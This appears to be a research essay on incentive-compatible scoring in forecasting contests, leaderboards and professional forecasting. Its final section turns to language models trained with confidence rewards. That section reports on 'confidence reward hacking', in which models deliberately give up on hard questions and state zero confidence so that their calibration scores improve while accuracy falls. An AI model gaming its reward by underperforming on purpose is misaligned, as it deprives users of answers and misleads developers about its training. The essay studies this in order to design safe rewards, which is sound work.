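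The drawback is that the best forecaster rarely wins. With n entrants, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 300 entrants even a perfect forecaster has at most a 0.67% chance, however many questions there are. Witkowski and colleagues propose a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of the prize approaches 100%. Honesty is strictly best if forecasters believe that neither the outcome of one question nor their rivals' reports on it give any information about the other questions.

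Identifying the best forecaster by counting lottery wins takes many questions when the field is large. With n forecasters, each wins about T/n of the T lotteries, give or take √(T/n). If the best forecaster's average score beats its closest rival's by Δ, it wins about TΔ/n more lotteries on average. For that lead to be distinguishable from chance variation among all n forecasters, T has to be of order n log n/Δ². If everyone reported honestly, choosing the forecaster with the best total score would need only about log n/Δ² questions, which is 300 times fewer in a contest with 300 forecasters.

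Frongillo and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2021, based on algorithms that learn which experts to trust. One version, Soft Max, gives each contestant a chance of winning proportional to exp(−η × total Brier loss), where the organizer chooses η. If three contestants finish with total losses of 18, 20 and 25, their chances are 43%, 35% and 21% when η = 0.1, and 72%, 26% and 2% when η = 0.5.

A larger η picks the best contestant more reliably but brings back the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and has little chance of winning does best to report about 71% when η is 0.1 and 75% when it is 0.5. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), this approach keeps reports approximately honest and needs only on the order of log n questions, the same rate as the usual rule when contestants report honestly.

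### Lotteries when the standings are visible

All these rules could be used with a public leaderboard, but its effect depends on the rule. Under ELF, a forecaster's final chance of winning is an average over questions, so past results contribute a fixed amount that today's report can't change. Witkowski and colleagues confirm that forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if they see earlier outcomes and reports and update their beliefs.

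I-ELF also preserves the incentive to report honestly, provided the organizer waits until all forecasts are in before drawing the winner of any question. If the organizer announced winners along the way, a contestant too far behind to catch up would have no reason to report honestly on the remaining questions.

Under Soft Max, a contestant's best report stays close to its true belief. If the contestant has a small chance of winning, past losses multiply that chance by nearly the same factor whatever it reports today, so its place in the standings hardly affects its best report. The standings matter more for a favourite, but a small η keeps its chance of winning close to a linear function of today's score.

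| Rule | Are reports honest? | Questions needed to find a good forecaster among n | If standings are visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total wins | Roughly, in some close two-person contests | Order log n if reports are honest | Reports depend on the lead |
| ELF | Yes | No number is enough in a large field | Still honest |
| I-ELF | Yes, if questions are independent | Order n log n | Still honest if draws wait until the end |
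| Soft Max | Approximately | Order log n | Approximately honest if η is small |

Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, no significant competition had used either the event lotteries or the online-learning approach. They think one important reason is that organizers don't want to pick the winner by chance.

Their alternative, WOMAC, uses no lottery. To score a question, it finds the contestants whose forecasts best fit the outcomes of the other questions, then scores everyone by how close they came to that group's average forecast. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A forecaster who said 6% gets a large Brier loss, but WOMAC might compare the 6% with a group average of 4% and give a small loss.

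In a 2023 contest with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters, WOMAC scores predicted performance on held-out questions better than Brier scores from the same number of questions did. The same held in a second contest with 58 questions and 304 forecasters. Whether WOMAC encourages honest reporting is less certain. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium if the organizer scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for the group average that WOMAC uses. Past contests can't show whether forecasters would report honestly under WOMAC, because their entrants were competing under different rules.

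### Scoring and prizes on forecasting sites

Sempere and Lawsen looked at the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus. They found the most serious problem on the first two, which ran on software from Cultivate Labs. Those sites averaged a forecaster's daily Brier losses over the time a question was open. Some questions close early if the event happens, and each day before an early closing then counts for much more because the average covers fewer days.

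Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister resigns at the end of the second week. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no", and everyone can safely say 0% after the second week. If the minister resigns, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If not, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says r during those weeks has an expected loss of

0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

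which is lowest at r = 74%. Saying 74% gives an expected loss of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for the honest 10%. A daily score stays proper only if each day's weight is independent of the outcome as well as of the reports.

The remedy is to divide by the time the question could have stayed open. Two weeks then count for 2/52 of a year whether or not the minister resigns, and the best report is 10% again. Sempere and Lawsen said that Metaculus already did this, although new users were often surprised to earn so few points on questions that closed early.

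They also found that the probabilities forecasters gave for Thailand's prime minister leaving office by April 2021 were suspiciously high at first, as the flawed score would encourage. They didn't think forecasters had done this deliberately. People may learn from the scores they get, or those who happen to forecast in the rewarded way may rise in the rankings. One question is weak evidence, since forecasters could have had other reasons to expect an early departure.

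Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the problem and had raised it during the US government tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed, but the other participants voted against changing the rule. Good Judgment's in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper score. Sempere and Lawsen guessed that the flaw had only a small effect on the project's published findings.

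Prizes for the top places were a separate problem on all three sites, which a proper score can't fix. When Sempere and his co-author posted an earlier version of their argument on a forum, a developer at Cultivate Labs replied that the company worried about creating perverse incentives. The company had tried awarding prizes by lottery, which "seemed somewhat helpful", and the developer recommended against giving most of the reward to the top few.

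The developer also defended the relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster with the crowd on each question. Skipping a question earns zero, so forecasters have less reason to avoid hard questions. But the score gives them little reason to correct small errors on important questions. If the crowd gives a dam a 3% chance of failing and a forecaster knows the true chance is almost zero, the correction improves the Brier loss by only 0.0009. A forecaster who wants a good average relative score would do better to skip the question, though one who wants a good total should still answer it.

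According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, all of the site's scores are based on the logarithmic score. Its peer scores compare each forecaster's logarithmic score with the average of the other forecasters' scores on the same question. As in Kilgour and Gerchak's scheme, subtracting that average preserves the incentive for honesty when forecasters want the best expected score.

The way an organizer converts those scores into prize money can still distort forecasts. Metaculus has divided prize pools among many accurate forecasters, which is less distorting than a single prize because a slightly better score usually earns slightly more money. But a shared pool can also reward risk. If shares were proportional to the square of each positive score, a forecaster with an even chance of scoring 5 or 15 would expect 125 units, compared with 100 for a certain score of 10. Treating negative scores as zero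 also encourages forecasters near the bottom to take risks, because they can gain from good luck but have nothing more to lose.

Even a fair lottery removes the incentive to exaggerate only if contestants care mainly about the prize. If the site also publishes a ranking, a forecaster may value first place more than a better chance of the money, and so still have an incentive to exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but acknowledge that organizers might then have to offer larger prizes to make up for the lost prestige.

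## Public scores, public forecasts and reputation

A public score can distort forecasts even when no prize depends on it, because forecasters know that rivals and clients learn from it.

### Copying the crowd

Suppose a rival's total Brier loss rises by 0.09 when an event happens. The loss on that question is (1 − r)², where r is the rival's forecast, so r must have been 70%. If the event had not happened, the same rise would imply a forecast of 30%. When several questions resolve between scoreboard updates, the rise shows only the sum of their losses, which many sets of forecasts could produce.

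The question has closed by then, but the information can help with related questions that are still open. If a rival correctly gave 95% to a result most people considered a toss-up, the rival may have a source that the others lack. Someone who recovers enough of a rival's forecasts can also learn how often events happen after the rival says 70%, and then calibeat the rival whenever its next forecast is visible. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell made this easier by displaying each forecaster's probabilities.

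Sempere and Lawsen prove that under a relative Brier score, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question does at least as well by entering the crowd's average as by skipping it. The relative score is the forecaster's own loss minus the average loss of the others. If m is their average forecast and y is the outcome, then

average of (p − y)² = (m − y)² + variance of the forecasts.

A forecaster who copies the group's mean forecast, m, has a loss of (m − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is lower than the group's average loss by the variance of the group's forecasts. For example, if three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90%, a copier who forecasts 70% has a loss about 0.027 below their average, whether or not the event happens.

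Metaculus's scores in 2021 also rewarded people for answering many questions. One of the two authors, who was in the site's top 50 at the time, believed someone could reach the top 100 within a few months just by entering the community median. At least one of the ten highest-ranked forecasters had been less accurate per question than the community prediction.

Someone with no other information has good reason to believe the crowd, so copying its forecast is honest, and a proper score can't discourage it. But copying makes the crowd's average slower to respond to news. Suppose ten people study a question and forecast 40%, and thirty others copy them. If news then raises the probability to 80% and only the ten update, the average rises to just 50%. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight.

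### What sharing costs

A forecaster that explains its reasoning to others loses nothing under an ordinary Brier score but loses its lead under a relative score. If it believes an event is 90% likely and everyone else says 60%, its expected lead is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, which disappears once the others know what it knows.

Public forecasts can even make lying worthwhile. Subtracting the others' average score from a forecaster's own preserves honesty only if the forecaster can't influence what the others report. A forecaster could gain by lying, for example, if a site scores a question on three days and the others copy the forecaster's first report on the second day, then stop paying attention.

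| Forecaster's reports | Others' reports | Expected lead, three days in total |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 60%, 90%, 90% | 0.09 |
| 30%, 90%, 90% | 60%, 30%, 30% | 0.45 |

The false report loses 0.27 relative to the others on the first day and gains 0.36 on each of the next two. If the others noticed the change and said 90% on the third day, lying would do no better than honesty. Sempere and Lawsen also describe a cruder trick, in which a forecaster opens extra accounts and enters bad forecasts from them to make the main account look better by comparison.

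There is more evidence that forecasters withhold information than that they lie. The ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus left comments on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they answered, with a median of 9%. One of them reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with money prizes, after realizing that it was "better for me not to share". Organizers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress began requiring at least three comments from each participant after a quiet first round. But writing comments also takes time, so the low rates don't show how much people would share if they weren't competing.

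Misleading information has been a problem on PredictIt, a political betting site. In July 2017, a little-known outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of US Senator Debbie Stabenow. The next day, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending at 70. A political scientist who investigated the poll thought its creators probably wanted attention more than profit.

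### Scores that leak the answers

In many machine learning contests, the answers already exist but the organizer keeps them hidden. Contestants repeatedly submit predictions for the same test data, and a leaderboard shows the score each time. A contestant can design submissions so that the scores reveal the answers.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two test cases, each belonging to category A, B or C. The contestant gives the three categories probabilities of 13.5%, 36.8% and 49.7% for the first case, and 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.1% for the second. The site returns the average logarithmic loss, which depends on the true categories.

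| | Second case is A | Second case is B | Second case is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First case is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First case is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine scores differ, so a score of 3.00 means that the first case is A and the second is B. On a larger test set, the contestant probes a few cases at a time and gives each category a probability of one third for the cases not yet probed. Each unprobed case adds ln 3 to the total loss whatever its category, so the contestant can subtract that amount for each one. Six cases have 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of answers, few enough for a computer to check every one.

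Whitehill tried this in a 2017 Kaggle contest to classify cervical scans. With fewer than 100 submissions, he recovered the categories of all 512 test images and reached fourth place out of 848 without training a classifier. The final ranking used a larger test set, and his entry fell to 225th because he had submitted only uniform guesses for the new images. Scoring a fixed, secret part of the test set on the leaderboard doesn't prevent the attack, since a contestant can still work out the answers in that part from repeated scores.

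A score that reports only accuracy also leaks information about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a contestant who submits random yes-or-no labels, keeps the submissions that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. Each submission kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, the vote would be right on about 57% of the scored cases but only 50% of any others.

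Their defence, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 0.01 and losses lie between 0 and 1, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the contestant makes. The Ladder also rounds scores to the margin, which removes the fine digits that the log-loss attack relies on.

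With k submissions and n hidden labels, the voting attack can cause an error of order √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's error is at most of order (log k/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten, but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.3. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed, so the protection had little downside there. The protection weakens if one contestant holds many accounts, because the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

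Removing the leaderboard could change how hard people work. Contestants who see that they are far behind may give up, while those who see that they are close may try harder. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2018) fitted a model to 55 Kaggle contests and found that results depended more on what contestants could see than on how organizers divided the prizes or restricted entry.

These attacks don't work directly on forecasts of future events. Nobody can score a forecast of next month's election today, and by the time the result is known, the site has stopped taking forecasts. A score can help an agent forecast a future event only if it gives information about related events or other people's forecasts.

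Some newer forecasting tests do have fixed answers, though. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,417 questions about past events, which AI agents research in a frozen collection of 15 million documents. The benchmark can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. An agent with an average score of 0.15 could improve that much by learning 38 of the answers, so an operator who scored repeated submissions on a public leaderboard would need something like the Ladder.

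### Looking well informed

Professional forecasters often have more to gain from their reputation than from any formal score. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare a forecaster who wants to seem well informed to clients with one who wants to win a contest. Both predict a number, such as next year's economic growth. Everyone shares a view of the number, and each forecaster also has private information.

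Suppose the common view is that growth will be 2%, the forecaster's private information points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is then 3%, halfway between them. Clients who take this forecast at face value can infer that the private information pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so it expects its private information to look a point too high. It would seem better informed if clients thought its information had pointed to 3%, and it can give that impression by forecasting 2.5%.

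In a contest for the closest forecast, the pull is the other way. Many rivals cluster around the common view, so a forecaster who is right far from it shares the prize with fewer people. If ν is the precision of the common view (one divided by its variance) and τ the precision of the private information, the weights on the private information are

honest: τ/(τ + ν)

reputation, with trusting clients: (τ/(τ + ν))²

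contest: (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/(2ν).

The table applies these formulas to the example, with a standard deviation of one percentage point for both sources of information.

| Forecaster's aim | Weight on private information | Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 3.0% | 0.50 |
| Reputation, with trusting clients | 0.25 | 2.5% | 0.63 |
| Reputation, with clients who expect shading | Direction only | 2.6% | 0.68 |
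| Winning a contest | 0.62 | 3.2% | 0.53 |

Clients may learn to expect shading and correct for it, but then the forecaster has a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, as a result, forecasts cannot be fully informative in equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether its information is above or below the common view, so its forecast is always 2.6% or 1.4%. These forecasts are right on average but less accurate than honest ones.

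If clients could commit to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, a forecaster would do best to report honestly, as under a proper score. The incentive to distort arises when clients also compare the forecast with the common view to work out what the forecaster knew. The direction of the distortion depends on the assumption that forecasters know no more about their own ability than clients do. A forecaster who knows they are skilled may exaggerate instead, because good forecasters depart from the common view more often.

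Real forecasters presumably care about both reputation and rank. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) combine these two aims, which bias forecasts in opposite directions, and find that forecasts are honest only when the biases exactly cancel.

### Do professionals shade or exaggerate?

Disagreement among forecasters isn't enough to show that they are forecasting strategically. In *Business Week*'s surveys of US growth from 1972 to 2004, the spread of forecasts was about 0.1 points wider for each extra point of error in the average forecast. Honest forecasters with different information would also disagree more in years that are hard to predict.

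A better test is the direction of errors. If forecasters shade their predictions toward the common view, growth should tend to exceed their forecasts when those forecasts are above the common view. If they exaggerate their differences from it, growth should tend to fall short. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies that found strong signs of exaggeration. Marinovic and colleagues, in their review, describe the evidence on financial analysts as mixed. Two studies of earnings forecasts found exaggeration, while the market's reaction to stock recommendations fits herding. Other studies found that less experienced analysts stay closer to the crowd, as expected of people who still have to earn a reputation. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) presents evidence that strategic incentives bias surveys of professional forecasters.

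These tests can't easily separate strategy from honest mistakes, because an analyst who overrates their own information will also exaggerate. Laboratory experiments can control the incentives more directly. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. Some of their other results did not fit the theory.

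### Why The Weather Channel overstated rain

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim compared the US broadcaster's forecasts with the weather at 42 places over 14 months in 2004–06. Its same-day forecasts gave rain an average chance of 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time. From April to September the gap was 8.6 percentage points. When the forecast was 20%, it rained 5.5% of the time.

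Reputation is an obvious explanation, but a simple model of it doesn't fit all the same-day forecasts. People complain more about a spoiled picnic than about an umbrella they didn't need, so a broadcaster might prefer to err towards rain. Suppose complaints make a squared error on a wet day count w times as much as one on a dry day. The best report for a true chance p is then wp/(wp + 1 − p). If w were about 4.3, a forecaster would report a 5.5% chance as 20%, but would also report a 50% chance as 81%. The same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

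Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias came from the company's editing process. Its meteorologists edited the probabilities indirectly, by changing a verbal description such as "partly cloudy". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the numbers that would fit the new words. The program counted anything below 30% as dry, so it apparently treated all low probabilities as nearly equivalent. Forecasts for eight days ahead, which the meteorologists rarely edited, were also 5.2 points too high on average. The bias is real, but it is weak evidence that a wish to avoid blame distorts forecasts.

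### Judging a forecaster over time

Clients often watch a forecaster revise its view of a single event, such as an election, before deciding whether to hire it. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) ask how clients should judge such a forecaster. In their model, a forecaster is either good or bad and receives new evidence each period about which of two outcomes is more likely. A good forecaster's evidence is more reliable, but both kinds want to be hired.

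If the client could see the evidence, it would judge the forecaster on consistency as well as accuracy, because reliable evidence tends to point the same way each time. But the client sees only the forecaster's reports, and a bad forecaster can fake consistency by repeating the same prediction. The best fixed rule is to pick one date, hire the forecaster if its prediction on that date proves correct, and ignore any later predictions.

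The proof relies on the client having only four possible responses to any series of reports: hire if the event happens, hire if it doesn't, always hire, or never hire. If some series guaranteed hiring, every forecaster would send it, and the client would learn nothing. So the forecaster's only useful choice is between the first two, which amounts to a single prediction. If later reports could change that choice, the forecaster would wait for more evidence, and the client would in effect be judging a later prediction.

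Waiting can make the test worse. Suppose each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a bad one, and both forecasters predict the outcome that most of their evidence supports.

| Pieces of evidence so far | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 25 | 100% | 85% | 15 points |
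| 101 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

Here the client should ask after five pieces of evidence. By the eve of the election, almost anyone can name the winner.

Deb and colleagues show that the same result can arise even if the client doesn't commit to the rule in advance. The rule requires an event with only two outcomes, and a client who is allowed to hire at random can sometimes do better. The rule also rewards a forecaster only for naming the more likely outcome, so the forecaster has no reason to distinguish 60% from 90%. When a client can observe many events, a proper score uses much more of what the forecaster knows.

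### Delayed, coarse and private scores

If an organizer withholds all scores and outcomes until the last forecast is in, contestants can't repair their records or respond to interim standings. Hiding the forecasts as well prevents copying. But without feedback, forecasters can't learn during the contest. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time will keep adding an avoidable 0.04, on average, to the Brier loss on each one. Long delays also weaken the incentive to be accurate. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading CSET-Foretell forecaster on a question that would earn many points if it resolved "yes", but could resolve "no" only years later: "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

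A shorter delay may even increase effort. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) find that contestants put in the most effort when a contest withholds feedback early on, then reveals successes at once, and awards the prize by a kind of raffle. Their contestants work towards a single success and make no forecasts, so the result doesn't show whether forecasters would report honestly. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) propose prizes that depend on what happens during a contest. Such prizes could give forecasters new thresholds to gamble on reaching.

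Coarse scores still provide some feedback. If a site rounds an average over 100 questions to two decimal places, it reveals the total loss only to within a range of 1, and a single Brier loss can never exceed 1. Rivals therefore can't work out the latest forecast. However, two forecasters whose averages differ by 0.004 may look identical, and that difference might matter to a client. Broad grades such as "gold" and "silver" also give a forecaster just below a boundary a reason to take risks.

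Private scores let forecasters learn without exposing them to rivals, but they don't stop a forecaster from gaming its calibration record. They also make it harder for outsiders to hold forecasters accountable, since forecasters can publicize their good results and withhold the rest. Anonymous forecasts may not be more honest than public ones. Deb and colleagues cite reports from industry that professionals often send anonymous surveys the same forecasts they have prepared for the public. Deb and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasters are truthful when they have no reason to lie, but if the public forecasts are strategically distorted, the anonymous copies will be too.

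Sempere and Lawsen suggest rewarding a group for its joint Brier score, so that members gain by sharing what they know. But if ten members split the reward equally, each gets only a tenth of the benefit of their own work. Sempere and Lawsen also propose paying each person partly for individual accuracy and partly for the crowd's. The payment must depend directly on those scores, so the organizer can't fix the total prize money in advance.

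For most forecasting sites, I would show forecasters their own Brier scores promptly and publish everyone's forecasts and scores after each question closes. Forecasters could then learn from their scores and clients could check the record, but rivals couldn't copy forecasts on open questions. Forecasters would still have an incentive to shade their forecasts, because clients could compare each one with the common view.

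## Language models trained on confidence rewards

A language model that states its confidence in an answer also writes the answer, so it can influence the outcome it is predicting, unlike a weather forecaster. It can always write a wrong answer, which makes it easy to forecast correctly by reporting zero confidence.

Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program gives every attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the better-rewarded ones more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not depend on verbalized confidence, the probability of being right that the model states with its answer, so a model that states 95% gets the same reward as one that gives the same answer and states 30%. Developers who want calibrated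 confidence have to add a reward for it.

A model's score can shape its confidence reports even if the model never sees the score. The training algorithm uses the reward from every attempt, and over thousands of attempts the model picks up habits that increase its reward, whether or not anyone intended them.

### Giving up for a better score

Suppose a right answer earns 1, and the program then subtracts k times the Brier penalty on the stated confidence c:

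reward if right = 1 − k(1 − c)²

reward if wrong = −k × c².

If the model's best attempt has a probability p of being right and it honestly says so, its expected reward is

p − kp(1 − p).

The model could instead write nonsense and state a confidence of 0. It is then certainly wrong and perfectly calibrated, so its reward is 0. Giving up is better than attempting an answer whenever the expected reward for the attempt, p − kp(1 − p), is negative, which happens when p is below 1 − 1/k. For k = 2, this covers every question the model has less than an even chance of answering correctly, while for k = 1 it covers none.

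Giving up earns 0 under every scheme in the table. At p = 0.3 and k = 2, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so giving up is better. With k = 1, the expected reward is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, so trying is better. The table shows the expected reward from an honest attempt under each scheme.

| Reward | p = 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
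| Correctness minus Brier penalty (k = 1) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty (k = 2) | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking". The Brier penalty is still proper, because whatever answer the model gives, it does best to state that answer's true chance of being right. But a proper penalty only determines the best report about a given event, and here the model chooses the event by choosing its answer, like the student who forecast that she would fail her exam and then failed on purpose.

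A model can also give up part of the time. Tan and colleagues describe one that tries to answer a random share of questions, writes nonsense for the rest, and states the same low confidence on every question. If k = 2 and the model has a 30% chance of being right when it tries, it could try one question in three and always state 10% confidence. Its expected reward would be −0.08, compared with −0.12 if it tried every question and stated 30%. If the model gives up only on certain questions, its overall accuracy may still rise during training, and the developer may not notice.

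The k = 1 reward comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025). *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) restates its guarantee that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. Giving up therefore never earns more than trying, but on hard questions trying earns little. With k = 1 the expected reward is p², where p is the probability of success, so an attempt with a 10% chance of success earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.10 when only correctness counts. With k = 0.5 the same attempt would earn 0.055.

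### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- Stating the true probability of being right gives the best expected reward.
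- With honest confidence, the expected reward rises with the probability of being right.

The first condition follows from the second, which is ordinary propriety. The third condition is new, and k = 2 fails it because an honest model receives a lower reward at 20% confidence than at 10%.

Their theorem replaces these conditions with a test on the two functions. A scheme passes if there is a function h, never positive, with

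h(c) = f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c,

and if f is at least as large as g at the lowest confidence the model can state. If h is zero somewhere, some misreports may tie with honesty. If h is negative everywhere, honest confidence and best effort are strictly optimal.

The equation follows from propriety, which requires the expected reward, p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c), to have zero slope in c at c = p. This ties the slopes of f and g together as shown. The slope at any other c is (c − p) × h(c), which is positive below p and negative above it, so the honest report earns the highest expected reward.

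The last part of the test deals with effort. When a model reports its confidence honestly, a small rise in p changes the expected reward at the rate f(p) − g(p). Improving therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap is smallest at 0%, and a developer needs to check it only there. With the Brier penalty, a right answer stated at 0% earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe exactly when k is at most 1.

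The logarithmic penalty fails at any weight if the model can state confidences arbitrarily close to zero, because the reward for a right answer then has no lower bound. Clipping confidences away from zero fixes this if the weight is small enough. In the experiments described below, the model states a whole number from 0 to 100, and the program treats 0 as about 0.5%. With a weight of 0.19 on the logarithmic loss, a right answer at 0.5% earns almost 0 and a wrong one slightly less, so the scheme passes.

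With a weight of 1, the same clipping doesn't help, because a right answer at 0.5% confidence earns −4.3 while a wrong one loses almost nothing. The developer would have to raise the minimum confidence to about 27%, where right and wrong answers both earn −0.31. The model could then no longer show users that an answer has only a 5% chance of being right.

### Quizzes that penalize wrong answers

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, 2026) argues that evaluations that score only accuracy encourage models to guess. It proposes announcing a confidence threshold t and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. With t = 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model is 60% sure, answering has an expected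 score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, the expected score is +0.6, so it should answer.

A quiz with one threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below that threshold. Jiayun Wu and co-authors, and separately Sean Wu and co-authors, therefore combined quizzes with every threshold into a single reward. The model states a confidence c, and the program enters the model's answer in each quiz with a threshold below c and abstains in the rest. If all thresholds have equal weight, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the reward equals Damani and co-authors' reward.

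This is the umbrella construction from the first section, with abstaining in place of leaving the umbrella at home. A model can't expect to gain by giving up, because an honest model enters only the quizzes in which it expects to gain or break even, so its expected total is never below zero. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable scheme is a weighted combination of such quizzes, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, where the amount for right answers is at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

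### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion), and Gemma 4 E2B. They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and a reading test, HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten short texts, two of which contain the information needed to answer it.

The experiments also used a modified version of HotpotQA, with two texts removed from each question. Easy questions keep both relevant texts, medium questions lose one, and hard questions lose both, so the model must rely on memory or guess. The program counts an abstention as a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 trained for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight attempts at each.

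The table shows Qwen 2.5's results on the modified test. The first three columns give accuracy, and the last two cover all questions together.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
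| Logarithmic, weight 0.19, clipped | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Brier or logarithmic penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.00 |

Models trained under the safe schemes were nearly as accurate as the one trained for correctness alone, while those trained under the unsafe schemes were much less accurate. With k = 2, the model gave 16% fewer right answers than the correctness-only model on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones. This matches the derivation, in which giving up raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is low.

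The last two columns would mislead a developer who looked only at confidence. The model's ECE and Brier score improved as it gave up more often. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply, because it gave 0 confidence to so many answers that were certain to be wrong. The Brier score can't detect the problem for the same reason that it can't compare forecasters who pick their own questions. Accuracy minus the Brier score does reveal it, falling from 0.21 for k = 1 to 0.17 for k = 2 and 0.05 for the logarithmic version. This difference is the average k = 1 reward, so giving up can't raise it.

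In responses from the last training step with k = 2, the model answered some questions and gave up on others. On one question, all eight attempts named the same production company, with confidences of 60 or 70 out of 100. On another, two attempts guessed "Hog" with confidences of 60 and 70, and the other six said "Unknown" or something similar with a confidence of 0. On a third, all eight gave up in this way. Tan and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but the accuracy figures suggest they are typical.

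The same experiments also tested Damani and co-authors' reward. Across the four data sets, training Qwen 2.5 with k = 1 instead of rewarding correctness alone reduced the ECE from 0.32–0.57 to 0.02–0.12. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each data set. Tan and colleagues report that Damani and co-authors also tried hackable rewards but found no clear case of hacking on practical data sets.

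### Why some models gave up and others didn't

Models didn't always give up when they had an incentive to. The table shows accuracy over all questions, before reinforcement learning and after training with each reward.

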